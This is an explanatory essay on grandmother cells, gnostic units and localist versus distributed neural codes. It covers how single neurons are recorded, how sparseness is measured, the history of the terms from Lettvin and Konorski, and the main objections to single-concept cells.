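# Grandmother cells, gnostic units and localist codes: what a neuron that responds to one concept does and does not show

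## Neurons, units and the codes they can form

Some neurons in the human brain respond to one person, place or object and to almost nothing else that experimenters have tried. Some units in artificial neural networks behave similarly. A *grandmother cell* responds to one individual, such as one's grandmother. A *gnostic unit*, a term from the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski, responds to the members of a category, such as old women or cups. Either might belong to a *localist code*, in which every familiar face, word or object has its own unit, or to a *distributed code*, in which only a pattern across many units identifies anything.

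The same recording can fit more than one of these descriptions. A neuron that fires for one face out of thirty may be a grandmother cell, or it may also fire for faces that the experimenter did not show. The neutral term is *single-concept unit*, which means a unit that has responded to only one concept in the tests made so far. A "unit" can be a neuron in a brain or an element of an artificial network.

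### From a voltage to a response

A neuron signals by firing: the voltage across its membrane jumps for about a millisecond, and a fine wire near the cell picks up the pulse, or spike. Surgeons place such wires in people only where they need electrodes anyway. In *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, Kubska and Kamiński (2021) report that most of the research involves patients with epilepsy whose doctors are monitoring their seizures. The usual electrode is a hollow rod 1.25 millimetres across. *Single-neuron representations of odours in the human brain* describes a bundle of eight recording wires, each 40 micrometres thick, and a reference wire running through the rod.

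One wire often picks up several neurons at once. Researchers separate them by *spike sorting*, in which software groups the spikes by shape and a person then checks the groups. This works because each cell's spikes have a fairly constant shape when recorded from the same wire. After a spike, a neuron needs a few milliseconds before it can fire again, so a group with many shorter gaps between spikes probably mixes two cells. *Human neuron activity during an 83-minute movie* reports recordings of 2,286 neurons from 29 patients, about 79 per session and two on each wire that yielded any. That is a large number for this kind of work, but the medial temporal lobe, the memory region where the best-known selective neurons were found, holds about a billion.

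To measure a neuron's response to a picture, the experimenter shows the picture several times, counts the spikes in a short window after each appearance, and compares the firing rate with the rate when no picture is shown. The comparison is necessary because neurons are rarely silent. In *Cortical coding*, Rolls describes a neuron in a monkey's visual cortex that fired 20 times a second when the monkey had nothing to look at. Faces in profile raised the rate most, and a few pictures lowered it slightly. Saying that a neuron "fires for Ada" therefore means that it fires more than usual when Ada appears.

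The method also favours some neurons over others. *Comparative analysis of spike-sorters in large-scale brainstem recordings* points out that a wire outside the cell detects only neurons that are already active or that the experimenter can activate with a stimulus. A neuron that responds to one person may therefore never be counted if that person is missing from the picture set.

### Activation in an artificial network

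McClelland and Rumelhart (1985), in *Distributed Memory and the Representation of General and Specific Information*, described a network of simple processing elements that send each other excitatory and inhibitory signals through modifiable connections. Each connection has a weight. In the standard scheme a unit multiplies every incoming signal *x* by the weight *w* of its connection, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function *f*:

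activation = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ)

A researcher can read this number exactly, for every unit in the network and for as many inputs as time allows.

Suppose that Ada is a grandmother with white hair and a mole on her cheek. Beth is another old woman, with white hair but no mole, and a cup has neither. A unit has one input for white hair and one for the mole, each with a weight of 0.5, and *f* returns the weighted sum unchanged. The activation is 1 for Ada, 0.5 for Beth and 0 for the cup. The unit responds to Beth because she shares Ada's white hair. Plaut and McClelland explain in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain* that because a unit adds up its inputs, a unit that responds to one pattern tends to respond to similar ones, and its weights must grow larger to override the resemblance. A threshold can also remove the response to Beth. If *f* returns 0 for any sum up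 to 0.5, and twice the excess for anything higher, the unit gives 1 for Ada and 0 for Beth.

### Three pictures and four units

The table gives the responses of four units to one picture each of Ada, Beth and the cup, with 1 for the strongest response and 0 for none.

| | Ada | Beth | Cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Unit 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Unit 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Unit 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

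*Selectivity* is how few of the tested things a unit responds to, and unit 1 is the most selective of the four. *Invariance* is how far a unit keeps responding to the same thing when its appearance or medium changes. The table cannot show invariance, because Ada appears in it only once. Kubska and Kamiński report neurons that responded to different photographs of a person, to pencil sketches and to the person's written name. A unit can be extremely selective without being invariant. It might fire for one photograph of Ada and for no other, and its response would then depend more on the photograph than on Ada. In *Grandmother Cells and Distributed Representations*, Thorpe therefore includes both properties in the concept of a grandmother cell.

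*Sparseness* is a matter of shares, and researchers take it in two directions: the share of things that activate one unit, or the share of units that one thing activates. For a single unit, Rolls divides the square of the mean response by the mean of the squared responses:

*a* = (Σ*r*/*S*)² / (Σ*r*²/*S*)

where *r* is the response to each picture and *S* the number of pictures. A low value means a sparse response. Unit 1 comes out at 0.33, unit 3 at 0.60, and units 2 and 4 at 0.67. These values depend heavily on the choice of pictures. Add 65 pictures that leave unit 1 unmoved and its value drops from 0.33 to 1/68, or about 0.015, although nothing about the unit has changed.

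The same formula can be applied to a column. Across the four units, the value is 1 for Ada, 0.45 for Beth and 0.25 for the cup. Some authors reverse the scale. *Bidirectional generative adversarial representation learning for natural stimulus synthesis* uses a version from earlier work on vision in which values close to 1 indicate sparse responses, so the direction of the scale needs to be checked before figures from different laboratories are compared.

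### Local and distributed codes

A code relates things to patterns of activity. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) gave the definitions that the later dispute starts from. In a local representation, each entity has its own computing element. In a distributed representation, a pattern of activity over many elements represents each entity, and each element helps represent many entities. Three on-off units are enough to illustrate both.

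| | Local code | Distributed code |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1 0 0 | 1 1 0 |
| Beth | 0 1 0 | 1 0 1 |
| Cup | 0 0 1 | 0 1 1 |

In the local code, one active unit is enough to identify the picture. In the distributed code, the middle unit fires for both Ada and the cup, so identifying the picture also requires knowing what the other two units are doing. If an experimenter recorded only that middle unit and showed it only Ada and Beth, the unit would fire for Ada but not for Beth and would look exactly like a grandmother cell.

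Distributed codes can represent more things than local codes with the same number of units. In a strictly local code, *n* on-off units can stand for *n* things, while a distributed code has 2ⁿ possible patterns. With 20 units, that is 20 things compared with over a million patterns, though a working system could not use all the patterns reliably. A distributed code can also give similar things similar patterns. Hinton and colleagues give the example of learning that chimpanzees like onions. If gorillas have a similar pattern over the same units, the change in the connections also alters expectations about gorillas. This is useful when the resemblance is a good guide and harmful when the items are unrelated. A local unit makes it convenient to attach an arbitrary fact, such as a name, to an item.

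The terms "local" and "distributed" mean little unless we specify what the code represents. Plaut and McClelland give the example of a reading model with one layer of units for letters and another for words. The letter layer is local with respect to letters but distributed with respect to words, since a word activates several letter units and each letter unit helps represent many words.

The two kinds of code can also be hard to tell apart from activity alone. Most localists allow spare copies of a unit and expect weaker responses to look-alikes. In *Localist models are compatible with information measures*, Page (2017) requires only that each familiar member of the set have at least one unit that responds to it most strongly. So even in a localist system, many units may respond to one face, and any of them may also respond to many other faces. Hinton and colleagues had already conceded that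 the two codes are hard to distinguish clearly once activity spreads from one local unit to its neighbours.

### Four questions about one unit

Arguments about selective units often run together four questions:

- What kind of thing does the unit respond to, an individual or a category?
- How many things does it respond to?
- How many units respond to one thing?
- What does the rest of the system do with the unit's activity?

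Units 2 and 4 show that the number of things a unit responds to is a separate question from what kind of things they are. Both units respond to two of the three pictures, so they are equally sparse, but one responds to two old women, who form an obvious category, and the other to a woman and a cup, which do not. Even a very sparse unit can respond to things with no apparent connection. Plaut and McClelland, replying to the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers's defence of grandmother cells, complain that he partly conflates sparseness with how related the things a unit responds to are.

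The number of things a unit responds to is also easy to confuse with the number of units that respond to a thing. Averaged over a whole table, the share of things per unit equals the share of units per thing, because both count the same filled cells (7 out of 12 here, if Beth's half response counts). But a single row does not show how full any column is. Unit 1 responds only to Ada, yet all four units respond to her. Finding a very selective neuron therefore does not show whether ten neurons or ten million fire for the same person.

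The table doesn't show what the system does with the activity. Thomas and French (2016), in *Grandmother cells*, imagine a machine that measures a customer's health and serves pie, salad, noodles or steak. Four outputs fetch the food, while a fifth learns from the same inputs but only lights a lamp whose colour matches the dish. Someone recording from the fifth output could tell which dish was being served, but cutting its wire wouldn't affect the food. A grandmother cell could have the same response profile in any of three roles. It could be a "dead end" like the fifth output, with no onward connections; a "bottleneck", through which nearly all the activity that leads to saying "Hi, Grandma" has to pass; or "integrated", contributing alongside many less selective neurons. Thomas and French think the last is most likely.

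Their main evidence comes from recordings of 219 neurons in monkeys that were telling pictures of trees from pictures of other things. A pattern-classifying program used the recordings to identify which kind of picture the monkey had seen, and was right 83% of the time. Leaving out the 57 neurons that responded to only one of the two kinds made no significant difference, but leaving out 49 neurons that responded to both kinds and preferred one made the program much less accurate. This is good evidence that the information was available without the most selective cells. It is weaker evidence about what the monkey relied on, because the researchers left neurons out only when analyzing the data, and the monkey still had them all while doing the task.

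### One more picture

Unit 1 looks like a grandmother cell for Ada, but a unit with a strong connection from the mole and none from anything else would give the same row in the table. A picture of a young man with a mole on his cheek could show whether Unit 1 responds only to the mole. Plaut and McClelland raise this doubt about one neuron, out of 850 in a study of monkeys, that responded strongly to one face among 27 and weakly to another. Unless someone systematically varies the face that produces the strong response, it is hard to know whether the cell responds to the whole face or to some part that happens to be distinctive in that set. They add that nobody can establish that a neuron responds to one thing without testing it on all possible things. That is true, but it applies to any claim that a unit responds to nothing else, and a large, well-chosen set of pictures can still provide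 good evidence. Unit 1 might also fall short of being a grandmother cell because it doesn't respond when Ada turns her head.

Unit 2 responds as a gnostic unit for old women would. A picture of Clara, a third old woman, would test this. If the unit doesn't respond to her, it responds to two individuals, and the experimenter imposed the category. If it fires for Clara and also for a young man, the category is wider than old women. The classification can also depend on which things the viewer distinguishes. Kubska and Kamiński describe a neuron that fired for both the Sydney Opera House and the Bahá'í temple in India. The patient did not distinguish between the buildings, so firing for both does not show that the neuron responded to two concepts.

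A localist can explain unit 3's half response to Beth by saying that the unit stands for Ada and that Beth resembles her. Page gives the example of his grandmother and great-aunt, who looked alike, so a cell for the great-aunt should respond noticeably, but less than fully, to a picture of the grandmother. On a distributed reading, the half response is part of the pattern that stands for Beth. It would count against the localist reading if unit 3 fired more strongly for a picture of Ada's sister than it ever did for Ada, because it would then not be Ada's unit.

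Unit 4 most naturally suggests a distributed code. Plaut and McClelland call a response to several apparently unrelated things *multiplex*, and people who study artificial networks usually call such a unit *polysemantic*. A picture of a different cup would help test this interpretation. If the only cup the unit responds to is the one Ada drinks from, its two responses are related, and it begins to look like a unit for Ada and things associated with her. In a brain, the sorting software may instead have merged the signals of two neighbouring neurons, each responding to one of the pictures.

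Coltheart (2017), in *Grandmother cells and the distinction between local and distributed representation*, defines a grandmother cell as one that responds selectively to just one physical object, and a gnostic unit as one that responds selectively to all members of a category of physical objects. He counts both as local representations but holds that not every local representation is a grandmother cell.

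## Grandmother cells: a unit for one individual

Neuroscientists had used the phrase "grandmother cell" for several different ideas over nearly fifty years before Coltheart tied it to a single physical object. Some of the best-known arguments against grandmother cells work against only one of those ideas.

### From the pontifical cell to the grandmother cell

In 1890 the psychologist William James described a "central or pontifical" brain cell, which all the other cells influence and to which consciousness is attached. The physiologist Charles Sherrington took up the phrase in 1940 and rejected the idea in favour of "a million-fold democracy whose each unit is a cell". Gross (2002), in *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"*, treats both men as discussing a single cell on which everything converges.

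Edwards (2016), in *Distinguishing Representations as Origin and Representations as Input*, disagrees. James's cell is the "me" cell, which receives everything a person experiences. On Edwards's reading, Sherrington had in mind a cell that recognises one kind of thing. In this scheme, thousands of receptors feed a smaller number of cells, those feed fewer still, and at the tip of the pyramid one cell fires for a dog. Other pyramids end in a cell for a cat or for grandmother. The words that Gross quotes from Sherrington, "one ultimate 'pontifical nerve-cell'", fit James's idea better, but the pyramid is much closer to what later writers meant by a grandmother cell. The cell at its tip would be what Gross calls a *labelled line*, meaning that its firing stands for grandmother because of the cell's connections, regardless of the timing of its spikes.

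The grandmother in "grandmother cell" comes from a joke that Jerry Lettvin, a neuroscientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told his students. In it, his imaginary cousin Akakhi Akakhievitch, a neurosurgeon in the Urals, found about 18,000 neurons that responded only to a mother, whether she was alive or stuffed, upright or upside down, in a photograph or in a caricature. Akakhievitch destroyed all of these cells in Portnoy, the mother-obsessed hero of Philip Roth's novel *Portnoy's Complaint*. Afterward, Portnoy remembered his father, a red dress moving around the house and blintzes on Thursdays, but he could not say who had worn the dress or cooked the blintzes. He still knew what a mother was, but had no concept of his own mother. Akakhievitch then began studying grandmother cells.

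Gross dates the story to 1967 in his abstract but to "around 1969" in the body of his article. The later date is more likely. Roth's novel came out in 1969, and Gross writes in the abstract that Konorski had developed a similar idea "a few years earlier", but Konorski's book was published in 1967. Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, also gives 1969. The novel isn't conclusive evidence, because the surviving text of the story comes from a letter that Lettvin sent to the neuroscientist Horace Barlow in 1995, and Lettvin may have added Portnoy in a later telling.

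Barwich thinks that Lettvin was mocking the idea of a cell for a complex concept. But Lettvin had spent the late 1950s studying selective cells, including the "bug detectors" that Barlow had described in the frog's retina in 1953. Gross presumes that this work inspired the story.

The phrase spread quickly in the early 1970s, mostly without Lettvin's story. Barlow criticised grandmother cells in 1972 without defining them. A year later Colin Blakemore, another vision researcher, asked readers of *New Scientist* whether they really had "a certain nerve cell" for recognising their grandmother. According to Barwich, few people knew the story before the mid-1990s, and she quotes a passage on the visual cortex that says it is unclear why the usual example was a grandmother. Textbooks then used the grandmother cell as a foil for distributed coding. As a result, a generation of readers learned the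 phrase, with "cell" in the singular, without learning that Lettvin's story had 18,000 cells.

Barlow's own proposal fell between a single pontifical cell and a democracy of cells. His *Single Units and Sensation* (1972) includes the principle that the sensory system represents a stimulus as completely as possible with the fewest active neurons. He called these neurons "cardinal" cells, because cardinals rank below the pope and there are more of them. Edwards estimates that a grandmother might take perhaps a thousand, each standing for a different aspect of her, such as her nose or mouth, and combining with the others somewhat as words do in a sentence. A nose cell could also help to represent a stranger with a similar nose, so a cardinal cell is not a grandmother cell. Edwards adds that something further along must still receive these signals together for the brain to recognise grandmother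 and act accordingly. Barlow's proposal therefore leaves open whether there is a grandmother cell at that next stage.

### Three versions of the idea

With Ada as the grandmother, the phrase can mean any of the following.

- **The one-cell version.** Exactly one neuron responds to Ada, and it responds to nothing else.
- **The exclusive version.** Many neurons respond to Ada, and each of them responds to nothing else.
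- **The best-response version.** One or more neurons respond most strongly to Ada, and more weakly to people who resemble her.

None of the people named here claims that only one cell represents each individual. In Lettvin's story, the surgeon has to destroy thousands of cells to remove a patient's concept of his mother. Gross says that there might be many grandmother cells for one grandmother, with the same response properties. Most localists also allow duplicate cells. Proving that Ada is not represented by just one neuron would therefore not refute any of these views.

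Gross's definition describes the exclusive version, since it requires that the cell respond *only* to a specific, complex and meaningful stimulus. This requirement is very strict, and Gross notes that even the most selective face cells in monkeys usually respond weakly to other faces. He suggests that a group of "grandmother or near grandmother cells" may represent a particular grandmother.

Bowers defends the best-response version in *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, and adds that the brain identifies the thing a neuron responds to most when that neuron's firing passes a threshold. He claims that everyone sympathetic to grandmother cells, including Gross, has held this view from the start. That isn't quite right, because Gross's definition includes the word "only". But Bowers is right that a neuron's weak responses to other people do not refute his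 own version.

Such a threshold might fail when a face is partly hidden. Suppose that Ada's cell fires 20 times a second for Ada and 9 times for Beth, so a threshold of 15 separates them. If Ada covers half her face with a newspaper and her cell fires only 8 times a second, she falls below the threshold, but lowering it to 8 would mean mistaking Beth for Ada. The brain could solve this by comparing cells. Suppose Beth has her own cell, which fires 20 times a second for Beth and 4 times for the half-hidden Ada. In each case, the cell with the higher rate belongs to the right woman. Recognising Ada would then depend on Beth's cell as well as her own, although each cell would still stand for one person.

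### The death of a cell

The best-known objection is that the cell could die. If a single neuron represented Ada, its death would make a person lose the concept of Ada and nothing else. Neurons do die, but people don't suddenly lose just one acquaintance this way, so no single neuron represents Ada.

The argument is sound only if there is a single cell. Suppose that each neuron has a one in ten chance of dying during a person's life. If people had one cell for Ada, one person in ten would lose it. If they had ten copies that died independently, one person in ten billion would lose them all. Neighboring copies would not die independently, because a stroke can destroy a whole patch of tissue, so the protection also depends on how widely the copies are spread.

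The objection therefore defeats the one-cell version but not the exclusive version. It also counts against the best-response version if only one cell responds best to each person, because the objection depends on how many copies there are, not how sharply each is tuned. However, every spare cell for Ada is one that cannot be reserved for someone else.

### Yellow Volkswagens

The objection from combinations is that grandmother cells would require too many neurons. *From Simple Receptors to Complex Multimodal Percepts*, a 2012 review of how the brain combines features, gives the example of detecting a yellow triangle above a blue square. Under combination coding, which the review treats as another name for the grandmother-cell hypothesis, each possible combination of features needs its own neuron. Ten shapes and ten colours give 100 possible figures for each position. A display with two positions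 can therefore show 10,000 combinations, and one with five positions can show ten billion, which is ten times the number of neurons in the medial temporal lobe. The usual example in this debate is a yellow Volkswagen. If it needs its own cell, so do a red Volkswagen and a yellow one seen from behind.

The argument is that the theory must be false because every combination we can tell apart needs its own cell, and there are more such combinations than neurons. Defenders of grandmother cells agree that the combinations outnumber the neurons but deny that every combination needs a cell.

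Part of their reply is that a single cell can fire for a Volkswagen of any colour, seen from any side. This invariance removes the need for a separate cell for each colour and view, while other neurons encode that a particular car is yellow and facing left. Lettvin's mother cells already had this property.

The rest of the reply is that only familiar things have cells. Doris Tsao, who studies face cells in monkeys, said in a 2017 interview that there are six billion people on earth and nobody has six billion cells for faces. Bowers answered that nobody had proposed cells for strangers. Plaut and McClelland raised a similar difficulty about a particular tulip in a vase on McClelland's dining table. Bowers replied that the tulip needs its own unit only if McClelland can tell it from other tulips. Otherwise a unit for tulips in general is enough, and the vivid look of this tulip might come from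 all the neurons active across the visual system.

I find it hard to see what is left of the objection as an argument about counting.

The reply leaves a problem unsolved. When a yellow Volkswagen stands next to a red Ford, the cells for yellow, red, Volkswagen and Ford all fire, and the same four would fire if the cars swapped colours. Working out which colour goes with which car is called the *binding problem*. The 2012 review lists combination coding as one proposed solution, but a theory with cells only for familiar things needs another solution for new combinations, as distributed codes do.

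The objection defeats all three versions if every distinguishable sight needs its own cell, but none of them if only familiar people and objects do. In the second case, however, it is hard to say what counts as one familiar thing.

### The odds of finding one

Suppose the medial temporal lobe contains exactly one cell for Ada. An experimenter who records from 79 neurons, the average number per session in the movie recordings described earlier, has about one chance in 13 million of including it. Yet researchers have found neurons that appear to respond to just one person, including one that fired for pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston, so either the brain has many such cells for each person or each cell also responds to many other things.

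Defenders choose the view that there are several copies of each cell, which again rules out the one-cell version. There must be enough copies to explain why researchers have found such cells, but few enough to leave cells for other people and objects. The table shows what follows from three numbers of copies, assuming a billion neurons sampled at random. The last column applies to the exclusive version, in which no two people or objects can share a cell.

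| Copies per person or object | Chance that a session of 79 neurons includes a cell for Ada | Most people and objects that exclusive cells could cover |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 13 million | 1 billion |
| 18,000 (Lettvin's story) | 1 in 700 | about 55,000 |
| 2 million | 1 in 7 | 500 |

The figure of 2 million comes from an estimate that Plaut and McClelland cite, based on recordings in patients, that a familiar thing activates about two in every thousand neurons in this region. If each of those neurons responded to only one thing, 500 people and objects would use up the whole lobe, and most people know far more than that. Thorpe points to the same difficulty, arguing that experimenters seem to find such cells too often for them to be grandmother cells.

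This is a serious problem for the exclusive version. Lettvin's 18,000 copies would allow for many acquaintances, but an experimenter who tested 100 familiar people would then find a cell for at least one of them in only about 13% of sessions. The best-response version is easier to defend, because the 2 million active neurons can include many that respond more strongly to someone else. But it has to explain why so many of them respond to Ada at all, and resemblance to Ada would have to account for much of that response.

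### One physical object

Coltheart defines a grandmother cell in terms of a single physical object, such as one's maternal grandmother, one's own right hand or one's own car. His definition leaves open how many copies of the cell there are.

Other writers are less strict. Thomas and French describe grandmother cells as firing for "specific objects or categories", and Bowers calls a person's grandmother a "familiar category". Coltheart objected in a comment on Bowers's post that a category is a class of things, whereas one's grandmother is a single thing. He quoted the argument in his 2017 paper that even a cell for a very narrow category is not a grandmother cell. Bowers answered that neurons may be selective at different levels, and that the Jennifer Aniston neuron is selective at a narrower level than a cell for hands. The two men seem to be counting different things, since all the views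 of Ada that a person has had form a class, but they are views of one woman.

A neuron that fires for any old woman would support the grandmother-cell hypothesis as Thomas and French state it, but not as Coltheart does. The distinction between an individual and a category also affects how such cells could arise. The psychologist David Rose, whom Barwich quotes, liked the term "grandmother cell" because everyone's grandmother is different, so the cell's wiring could not be innate. The same argument would not rule out innate wiring for faces in general.

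Lettvin's story only partly fits the definition. In the surgeon's recordings, the cells respond to "a mother", which sounds like a category and so suggests gnostic units. But when he removes them, Portnoy loses only the idea of his own mother and keeps the general idea of a mother, which suggests grandmother cells.

Coltheart's example of one's own car shows how much testing the definition requires. Plaut and McClelland mention that Plaut owned a 2001 Volkswagen Jetta. Suppose he has a neuron that fires for it and for no other car in the experiment. One test is to show him another Jetta of the same year and colour. If the neuron fires for that one too, even when he can see from the number plate that it isn't his, it responds to a type of car. Another test is to repeat the experiment after he sells the Jetta and buys a Ford. If the neuron now fires for the Ford instead, it was responding to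 whichever car he owned at the time rather than to one particular car. The neuron clearly meets the definition only if it still fires for the old Jetta, and no other car, after the sale.

Twins raise a different difficulty. Suppose Ada has an identical twin, Edith, whom her grandson has never heard of. If his neuron fires equally for both women, it responds to two physical objects, and on a literal reading it is not a grandmother cell. But he would also mistake Edith for Ada, so it seems odd to disqualify the cell for responding to both. Once he has learned about Edith, an experimenter could show him the same photograph twice, labelled first "Ada" and then "Edith". If the neuron responded less with the second label, its response would depend on who he thinks the woman is. Barwich describes a related result in which patients saw a blend of Bill Clinton's and George Bush's faces, and the neurons'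 responses followed which man the patients reported seeing. For neurons like these, "one person, as the viewer understands it" is a better description than "one physical object".

The definition fits worst when someone knows a person only by name. Ada's grandson may have heard a lot about her own grandmother, Agnes, without ever seeing even a photograph of her. A neuron that fires when he reads or hears "Agnes" has never responded to Agnes herself. It might be a unit for the word, which would make it a local representation but not a grandmother cell. An experimenter could test this by using the name for a different Agnes and by referring to Ada's grandmother as "the woman who ran the bakery". If the neuron fires only in the second case, it is responding to the person rather than the word. Gross's definition, which allows for "a single concept", would cover such a cell. Coltheart's would cover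 it only if someone's cell can respond to a physical object they have never seen.

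## Gnostic units: a unit for a category of percepts

Jerzy Konorski introduced the term "gnostic unit" for a neuron that stands for one familiar percept, such as a particular face, a known voice or the taste of a dish. Coltheart uses it for a neuron that responds to all members of a category, such as all hands or all cars. Konorski thought that monkey neurons that fire for faces confirmed his theory, but most of them fit Coltheart's definition better than Konorski's.

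### From spots of light to faces

*Some New Ideas Concerning the Physiological Mechanisms of Perception* (Konorski, 1967) starts from recordings that David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel made in anaesthetised cats. They found that the best stimulus for a cell becomes more complicated at each stage of the visual system. Cells in the lateral geniculate body, a relay between the eye and the cortex, respond best to small spots of a particular size. Cells in the first visual area of the cortex respond best to lines or edges at a particular angle. In the next areas, the best stimuli include corners and bars that stop at one end or both.

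Konorski explained this by convergence. If cells for spots in a row all send signals to one cell, that cell responds to a line. If two cells for lines at right angles send signals to another cell, it responds to a corner. Each cell is then the top of a pyramid whose base lies in the retina. A lower cell can belong to many pyramids, so there can be more pyramids than lower cells. Ten line cells, for example, form 45 pairs.

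Konorski next drew on everyday experience. People see faces, animals and objects, and they don't normally notice the separate lines and corners. Likewise, a listener recognises a friend's voice without being able to break it down into its component sounds. Konorski concluded that the visual system must continue beyond the stages that Hubel and Wiesel had studied. He defended this kind of self-observation in *Study of behavior* (Konorski, 2013), a manuscript from about 1970 published forty years after his death. He argued that researchers already trust people's reports of what they perceive when they measure perception, so they have no good reason to dismiss introspection in general.

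Konorski extended Hubel and Wiesel's principle to the top of the hierarchy. He proposed that single units there, which he called gnostic units, represent "unitary perceptions", in which a person recognises a known thing at once, without examining its parts. The psychologist Donald Hebb had instead proposed that a percept corresponds to a *cell assembly*, a group of neurons connected so strongly that activity in one can set off the rest. In Konorski's account, the lower "transit" units only supply input to gnostic units, which carry no record of the parts. This would explain why we see a face and not its edges. Like Lettvin, Konorski allowed for duplicates, assuming that each percept has a set of equivalent units.

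Konorski supported the proposal with familiar experiences. We can recognise someone from a sketch of a few lines, so the units for that face must require only its essential features. A proofreader overlooks a missing letter because the word's unit still responds to the altered pattern. When a change is too great, as when an acquaintance shaves off his beard, we may fail to recognise him.

### One percept, how many cells?

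Konorski admitted that nobody had recorded from a gnostic unit. Hubel and Wiesel were also cautious about extending their findings. In a 1965 passage that Gross quotes, they call it "anyone's guess" how far such analysis could go, and add that the three cortical areas they had studied explain only a little of how we perceive everyday shapes.

The weakest step is from a single percept to a single unit. Ada's grandson recognises her all at once, but he can't tell from that experience how many of his neurons are active. If twenty neurons each responded to Ada and to various other people, and only their combined activity led him to say "Ada", recognition could be just as immediate. Hebb's assemblies could also explain recognition from the sketch, since a few lines might activate part of an assembly and the connections would activate the rest.

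Konorski ended by considering whether the brain distinguishes messages by the timing of impulses, as in Morse code, or by which units receive them. He chose the second hypothesis because perceptions are numerous and distinct and the brain has billions of separate lines available. But most distributed codes also depend on which units are active. They differ from his theory in using combinations of units, so his argument against a Morse-like code doesn't favour gnostic units over distributed codes.

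People can notice a single edge if they try, and Konorski held that they do so by forming a special gnostic unit for it. Noticing the edge therefore wouldn't show that lower units contribute directly to perception, so introspection could hardly have proved him wrong.

### The evidence from brain damage

Konorski also drew on *agnosias*, in which brain damage impairs recognition but leaves sensation largely intact. He had seen such cases himself. According to Gross, he had treated many head wounds in an army hospital during the Second World War. Some patients cannot recognise the faces of people they know well, although they recognise other objects. Others have trouble recognising everyday objects by sight but recognise them immediately when they pick them up. Some can no longer recognise letters, and others hear sounds normally but cannot recognise words.

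Because these losses affect particular categories of percepts, Konorski inferred that units for the same category lie close together, in what he called a *gnostic field*. Gross reports that Konorski placed the field for faces in the ventral temporal cortex, on the underside of the brain, and connected face agnosia with the visual learning problems monkeys have after damage to a similar region.

The agnosias are much better evidence for fields than for units. Destroying a region specialised for faces would impair face recognition whether the region represented each face by dedicated units or by a pattern over many neurons. Thomas and French accept that units for individuals may exist, but argue from the agnosias that such units contribute little to recognition. If they mattered, some patients should lose one familiar face or object and keep the rest. They cite a review of 79 cases of category-specific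 loss, in which most cases involved living things, a few involved manufactured objects, and none involved just one familiar thing.

But Konorski's theory, in which recognition does depend on such units, also predicts the absence of patients who lose just one face. Konorski (1970), in *Pathophysiological mechanisms of speech on the basis of studies on aphasia*, held that the units for any one thing are numerous and scattered over the whole field. Suppose that an injury destroys 90% of the face field's units at random. A face with 50 units has about a 0.5% chance of losing all of them, while a face with only five has a 59% chance. The patient would lose many faces, most often those with the fewest units, but would be very unlikely to lose only Ada's.

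The same paper applies this idea to words. Patients who have lost most of their speech tend to keep words that they learned early, use often or associate with strong emotions. Konorski supposed that such words have more units. But a distributed code might produce the same result if early learning and frequent use strengthened the connections between the neurons that represent those words.

More specific evidence comes from a patient who had a severe disorder of spatial vision but could still read known words fluently. He could not read invented words, even though Polish spelling is regular, and he could not spell the words he knew. Konorski concluded from this that common words have single units of their own. The case suggests that he recognised each word as a whole instead of assembling it from letters, but a learned pattern across many units could also represent a whole word.

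### The discovery of face cells

Gross knew Konorski's work well and reviewed his book *Integrative Activity of the Brain* for *Science* in 1968. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Gross, Bender and Rocha-Miranda were recording from neurons in the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys, a region high in the visual hierarchy. In papers from 1969 and 1972, they reported neurons that fired selectively for hands and faces. Gross thinks that knowing about gnostic units probably prepared the group to notice these cells, as did Hubel and Wiesel's results and the local talk about grandmother cells. About ten years later, other laboratories began to replicate and extend the findings.

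Konorski saw the discovery as confirming his theory. It supported his prediction that single neurons respond to things as complex as faces, but most of the cells did not stand for a particular face. Even the most selective cells usually responded to other faces too.

Suppose one neuron fires 20 times a second for Ada's face, 19 for Clara's, 18 for Beth's and twice for a cup. Its firing distinguishes a face from a cup, but it is a poor guide to whose face it is, because a neuron's response to the same picture can easily vary by more than the one spike a second that separates Ada from Clara. If the neuron responds similarly to other faces, and not to other things, it is a gnostic unit for faces in Coltheart's sense. It is not a grandmother cell for Ada, even though it responds most strongly to her. Several such neurons, each responding most strongly to a different face, could still identify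 Ada together.

Konorski's account of learning does allow for broader units. Konorski wrote that the same gnostic units represent two things if their essential features do not differ. If the viewer then has to tell them apart, new units form for each, while units for their common features remain. A child who at first confuses Beth and Clara would have units that respond to both women, and would later add separate units for each. A unit for what all faces have in common would be an extreme case of a shared unit, but this extends Konorski's example, which involved only two similar patterns.

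Gross found little good evidence of gnostic units for fruit or tree branches, which monkeys should have if there are such units for every familiar thing. Training can, however, make inferior temporal neurons very selective for arbitrary objects. He suggests that monkeys need to distinguish faces more than bananas, and that faces are harder to tell apart because they look so alike. This may explain why face cells are so common, but it makes them a poor guide to how the brain represents everything else.

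Even a neuron that is clearly selective for a category may not respond to all its members. According to Thomas and French, some of the hand cells responded much less when the hand pointed in a different direction. In the experiment with trees described earlier, some neurons responded only to trees, but none responded to every tree. The category-selective neurons had an average sparseness of 0.15, on a scale where low values mean that few pictures produce a response. If half the pictures showed trees, a neuron that responded equally to every tree and to nothing else would score 0.5.

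Coltheart's "all members" would exclude these neurons if taken literally. A looser, more useful standard is that the unit should respond to most members of the category, including ones chosen after the experimenter has named it, but not to similar things outside it.

### Whose distinction is it?

The term "grandmother cell" has several meanings. Roy (2013), in *An extension of the localist representation theory*, argues that categories are complex concepts, so a cell that responds to a category counts as a grandmother cell. His examples include neurons in the human medial temporal lobe that respond to animals or houses, and "nest cells" in the mouse hippocampus that fire when the mouse sees a nest or a bed, wherever it is.

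| Source | What a gnostic unit responds to | Is it a grandmother cell? |
|---|---|---|
| Konorski | One familiar percept | He wrote before the phrase existed |
| Gross | A complex stimulus, such as a face or hand | "Virtually identical" |
| Thomas and French | A specific object or category | Yes |
| Roy | A complex stimulus | Yes, and so is a category cell |
| Coltheart | All members of a category | No |

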